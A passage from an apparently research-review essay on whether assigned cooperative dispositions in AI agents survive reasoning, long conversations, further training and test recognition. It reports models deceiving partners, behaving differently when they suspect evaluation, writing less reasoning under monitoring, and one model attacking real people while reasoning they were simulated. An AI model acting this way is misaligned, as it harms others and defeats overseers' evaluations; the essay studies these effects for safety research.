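The agent that dislikes being ahead stops even when the others are hungry. It can't eat, so its record of recent rewards stays at zero and it is never ahead of anyone, unless fines have pushed the others below zero. An agent that had learned the guilt formula perfectly would therefore leave the others without apples.

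The other tests have versions here too. Changing the colour of the waste is a kind of rewording. For a new game, the researcher could replace the waste with a lever that waters the field, which an agent that wants to help should learn to pull. Removing the beam that agents use to fine each other would show whether the agent cleans to avoid punishment. The researcher could alter the figures the agent sees for everyone's recent rewards so that the others look well fed. An agent that cleans out of habit would keep cleaning as before. The researcher could also search the network for activity that tracks the others' apples, hold it constant, and see whether the agent still responds to their needs.

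An agent may also fail these tests because it doesn't understand the situation. It sees only a small part of the map, so from the river it may not know whether anyone is in the field, and it has never encountered a fence. The researcher has to check that it can help in the new situation before concluding that it doesn't want to. Adding fences to a few training levels would solve this problem, much as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. But the agent might then learn to clean whenever it sees someone in the field, which is only a more detailed habit. On the first account, that agent has the same motive as one that cleans for the others' benefit, as long as their choices match. On the other two, the researcher would need another situation that the habit doesn't cover to tell the two agents apart.

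## Do tuned dispositions hold when conditions change?

Deployed agents also face changes that, unlike the fence in front of the apples, nobody designed as a test. A company may switch on step-by-step reasoning, a conversation may run to hundreds of turns, or a developer may retrain the model for another purpose. Most evidence on such changes comes from language models with their default dispositions, because few researchers have assigned a preference and then tried to dislodge it. If a default disposition changes easily, a preference that exists only in a prompt will probably be no more stable.

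### Reasoning before acting

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether models cooperate less when they reason first. In a one-off public goods game with four players, a model could keep its 100 points or put them all into a pool that doubled. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Although the prompt gave it no goal, the steps it wrote in one trial ended with "ensure self-interest".

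Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%. Some of that drop may come from the request itself, since asking a model to reconsider suggests that its first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then used six games to compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows the three cooperation games, with the result without reasoning first.

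| Models | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Flash-Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The results were less consistent in the other three games, which involved punishment. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. But DeepSeek-R1 demanded larger offers in the ultimatum game than DeepSeek-V3 did.

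The Claude comparison is the most informative because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning on, Claude gave less in the dictator game but still cooperated almost every time in the other two games. Each of the other pairs compares two separate models, so their much larger drops may come from other differences in training.

GPT-4o and o1 also played together in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. These figures appear to count only the extra points a group created by contributing, at most 4,000. If we add the 100 points each player received every round, a player in an all-GPT-4o group would have ended with about 2,000 points and one in an all-o1 group with about 1,200.

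In groups of two o1 and two GPT-4o players, the o1 players earned more than their partners by free-riding, and the GPT-4o players contributed less as the game went on. Overall cooperation ended below 50%. GPT-4o's default cooperation, which was stable among copies of itself, weakened among free-riders, although this may be sensible reciprocity rather than a lost disposition.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a 15-round public goods game where agents could choose to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The o3-mini agents' average payoff still fell from 43.7 tokens a round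 to 37.0, because they also punished each other more relative to how much they rewarded each other.

Newer models do not clearly show the same drop in cooperation when they reason first. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39–40% of the time with or without reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

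de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. Three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without reasoning. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. They also always cooperated in a game where cooperating is best for everyone, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the older models' choices. De Melo and colleagues can't credit the improvement to reasoning itself, since the newer models also differ in size and training.

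The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are both reasoning models, but in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, only o3 planned to withhold information.

Replacing a model with its successor can greatly change how often it cooperates. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A designer who adjusted a prompt for one version would have to measure its effect again on the next.

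### Long exchanges

In *persona drift*, a model's behaviour gradually moves away from its assigned role. A 2024 study cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that study used Llama-2-70B, now a very old model, in conversation with itself. One proposed cause is that the original instruction becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on each new reply.

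The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity along a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, over conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed close to the default assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in those about philosophy or a user's emotional problems.

Even long coding sessions can produce drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on records of such sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier part of the session, as coding tools do to save space, did not reliably restore the original persona. But the models were continuing sessions they hadn't produced themselves, so they might drift differently in their own.

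These studies mostly measure identity, tone and obedience to instructions. An agent could lose its persona's manner of speaking and still give away as many points as before. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation directly in *The Memory Curse*, although they assigned no personas. They had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

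When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long record of invented cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The models apparently kept reacting to old defections, which remain visible in a long record. Letting them answer without written reasoning often reduced the decline. The decline isn't inevitable, since the remaining ten combinations stayed at 95% cooperation or more at every length.

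Fine-tuning seems to help. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games, three of which were not in the training data. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to prefer cooperative moves in general instead of learning to think ahead.

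*Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned personas in simulated civic meetings. On one measure of consistency, fine-tuning reduced the average change between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. It helped in 12 of 18 comparisons.

### The last round

A selfish player who cooperates only to keep a useful partner has no reason to cooperate in the last round. The payoffs in de Melo and colleagues' game were 7, 5, 3 and 2, which are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with two points added to each. With these payoffs, a player who puts a weight of more than 2/3 on the partner's payoff should still cooperate in the last round if the partner cooperates.

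With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, so GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation looks more like an investment in future cooperation than concern for its partners. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its partner had a good reputation. Yet in Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Last-round behavior evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model.

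Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of Affonso's games, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for itself, but concedes that they may not think ahead when deciding whether to cooperate.

All these models had their default dispositions. The nearest evidence for an assigned one is from Sakai and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 mostly stopped defecting on cooperative partners in the last round once its prompt contained its own personality scores. A prompted disposition can therefore hold despite the incentive to defect in the last round, at least when the points can't be exchanged for anything. A harder test would keep increasing the points the model loses by being generous until it stopped following the persona.

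### Further training

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues that Affonso cites. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Something similar can happen to trust and cooperation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI chatbots. The sets of documents described the same tasks and settings and differed only in what the users wanted, which was mostly to help others in one set and mostly to exploit others in another. No document taught the models how to play a game.

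The models then played a trust game in which they could send up to \$10 and the amount sent was tripled. Models that had read about exploitative users expected less back and sent less to people than models that had read about helpful ones. The difference was larger in a simulation where five agents shared a resource. When one of the five had read about exploitative users, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within 12 months, and in every run that agent privately planned to mislead the others in the first month. When one had instead read about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

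Training on documents about exploitative users also lowered the models' scores on questions designed to detect emergent misalignment. The models' beliefs about users changed even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

A model that sends less in a trust game after training may care less about others, or may only expect less back from them. But after a record of ten generous exchanges with a chatbot user, both kinds of model expected about \$15 back if they sent the full \$10. The model trained on text about exploitative users sent \$3.70, and the other sent about \$8.60. Expectations can't explain that difference, and neither can greed, since a greedy player who expected \$15 back would send everything.

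A dictator game would be the clearest test. The models that had read about helpful users gave more to chatbot users on average, but the results for the other models varied considerably between training runs. Both kinds of model also sent more than the original Qwen did when they had no record of the other player, which is harder to interpret. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, reading about exploitative users did reduce the amount sent, from \$2.30 to \$1.10. Kumar and colleagues show that training on one subject can affect social behaviour well beyond it, but not how much of the effect is a changed social preference.

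They also didn't start with a model already tuned to be prosocial, so their results can't show how well such tuning would survive. Tennant and colleagues come closer, since their moral training largely reversed a selfish habit. Presumably training could also reverse a prosocial one.

### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. In separate work, AISI found that, when asked, every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use.

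This matters for social preferences because a model that cooperates only when it suspects a test will look much like one that always cooperates. Suppose it suspects a test 96% of the time, independently in each of ten games. It will cooperate in all ten 66% of the time. A researcher who started out thinking the two kinds of model equally likely should, after ten cooperative games, put the chance of the sincere kind at only 60%. (The real figure of 96% covers runs in which the model considered the possibility, not runs in which it was convinced.)

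The standard games are especially easy for models to recognise. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the public goods game would repeat, partly because the models might have read that cooperation is the best policy in a repeated game. Other researchers rename the moves, but a model can still identify a prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs. A model that recognises the game could also cooperate less, since textbooks present defection as the correct solution to the one-off version.

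Nobody yet knows how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested, or even in which direction. In audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

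Suspicion that a situation is simulated can even serve as an excuse for bad conduct. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good conduct in a test deserves less weight, because the model could easily be behaving well to win approval.

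A model's written reasoning will not always show whether a tuned disposition has held. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. Dividing \$100 requires far less thought, so a model may be able to do it without writing down its reasons. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

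### Four ways to set a preference, six tests

The table applies the six tests of motive to the four ways of setting an agent's social preference. "Passed" means the results are consistent with a lasting preference, though a habit might also produce them. For steering, the fourth test means removing the vector.

| Test | Reward terms | Prompts | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed |
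| Changing prices | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed |
| New games | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Removing the prompt or reward | Untested | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Removing observers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Intervening on internal activity | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |

- **Reward terms:** Researchers usually train a new policy for each game, and a finished policy runs without its reward anyway, so their results say little about what a given policy aims at.
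- **Prompts:** A description usually moves choices in the intended direction, but some of Han and colleagues' models did the opposite of what it called for, and its effect ends when a new conversation starts without it.
- **Steering:** The vector that Zhang and colleagues built changed choices in several games, but it may partly favour larger numbers, and without it the model returns to its default.
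- **Fine-tuning:** The trained behaviour continues without the reward, but Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian models repeated a familiar move in a game where their supposed aim required the other one.
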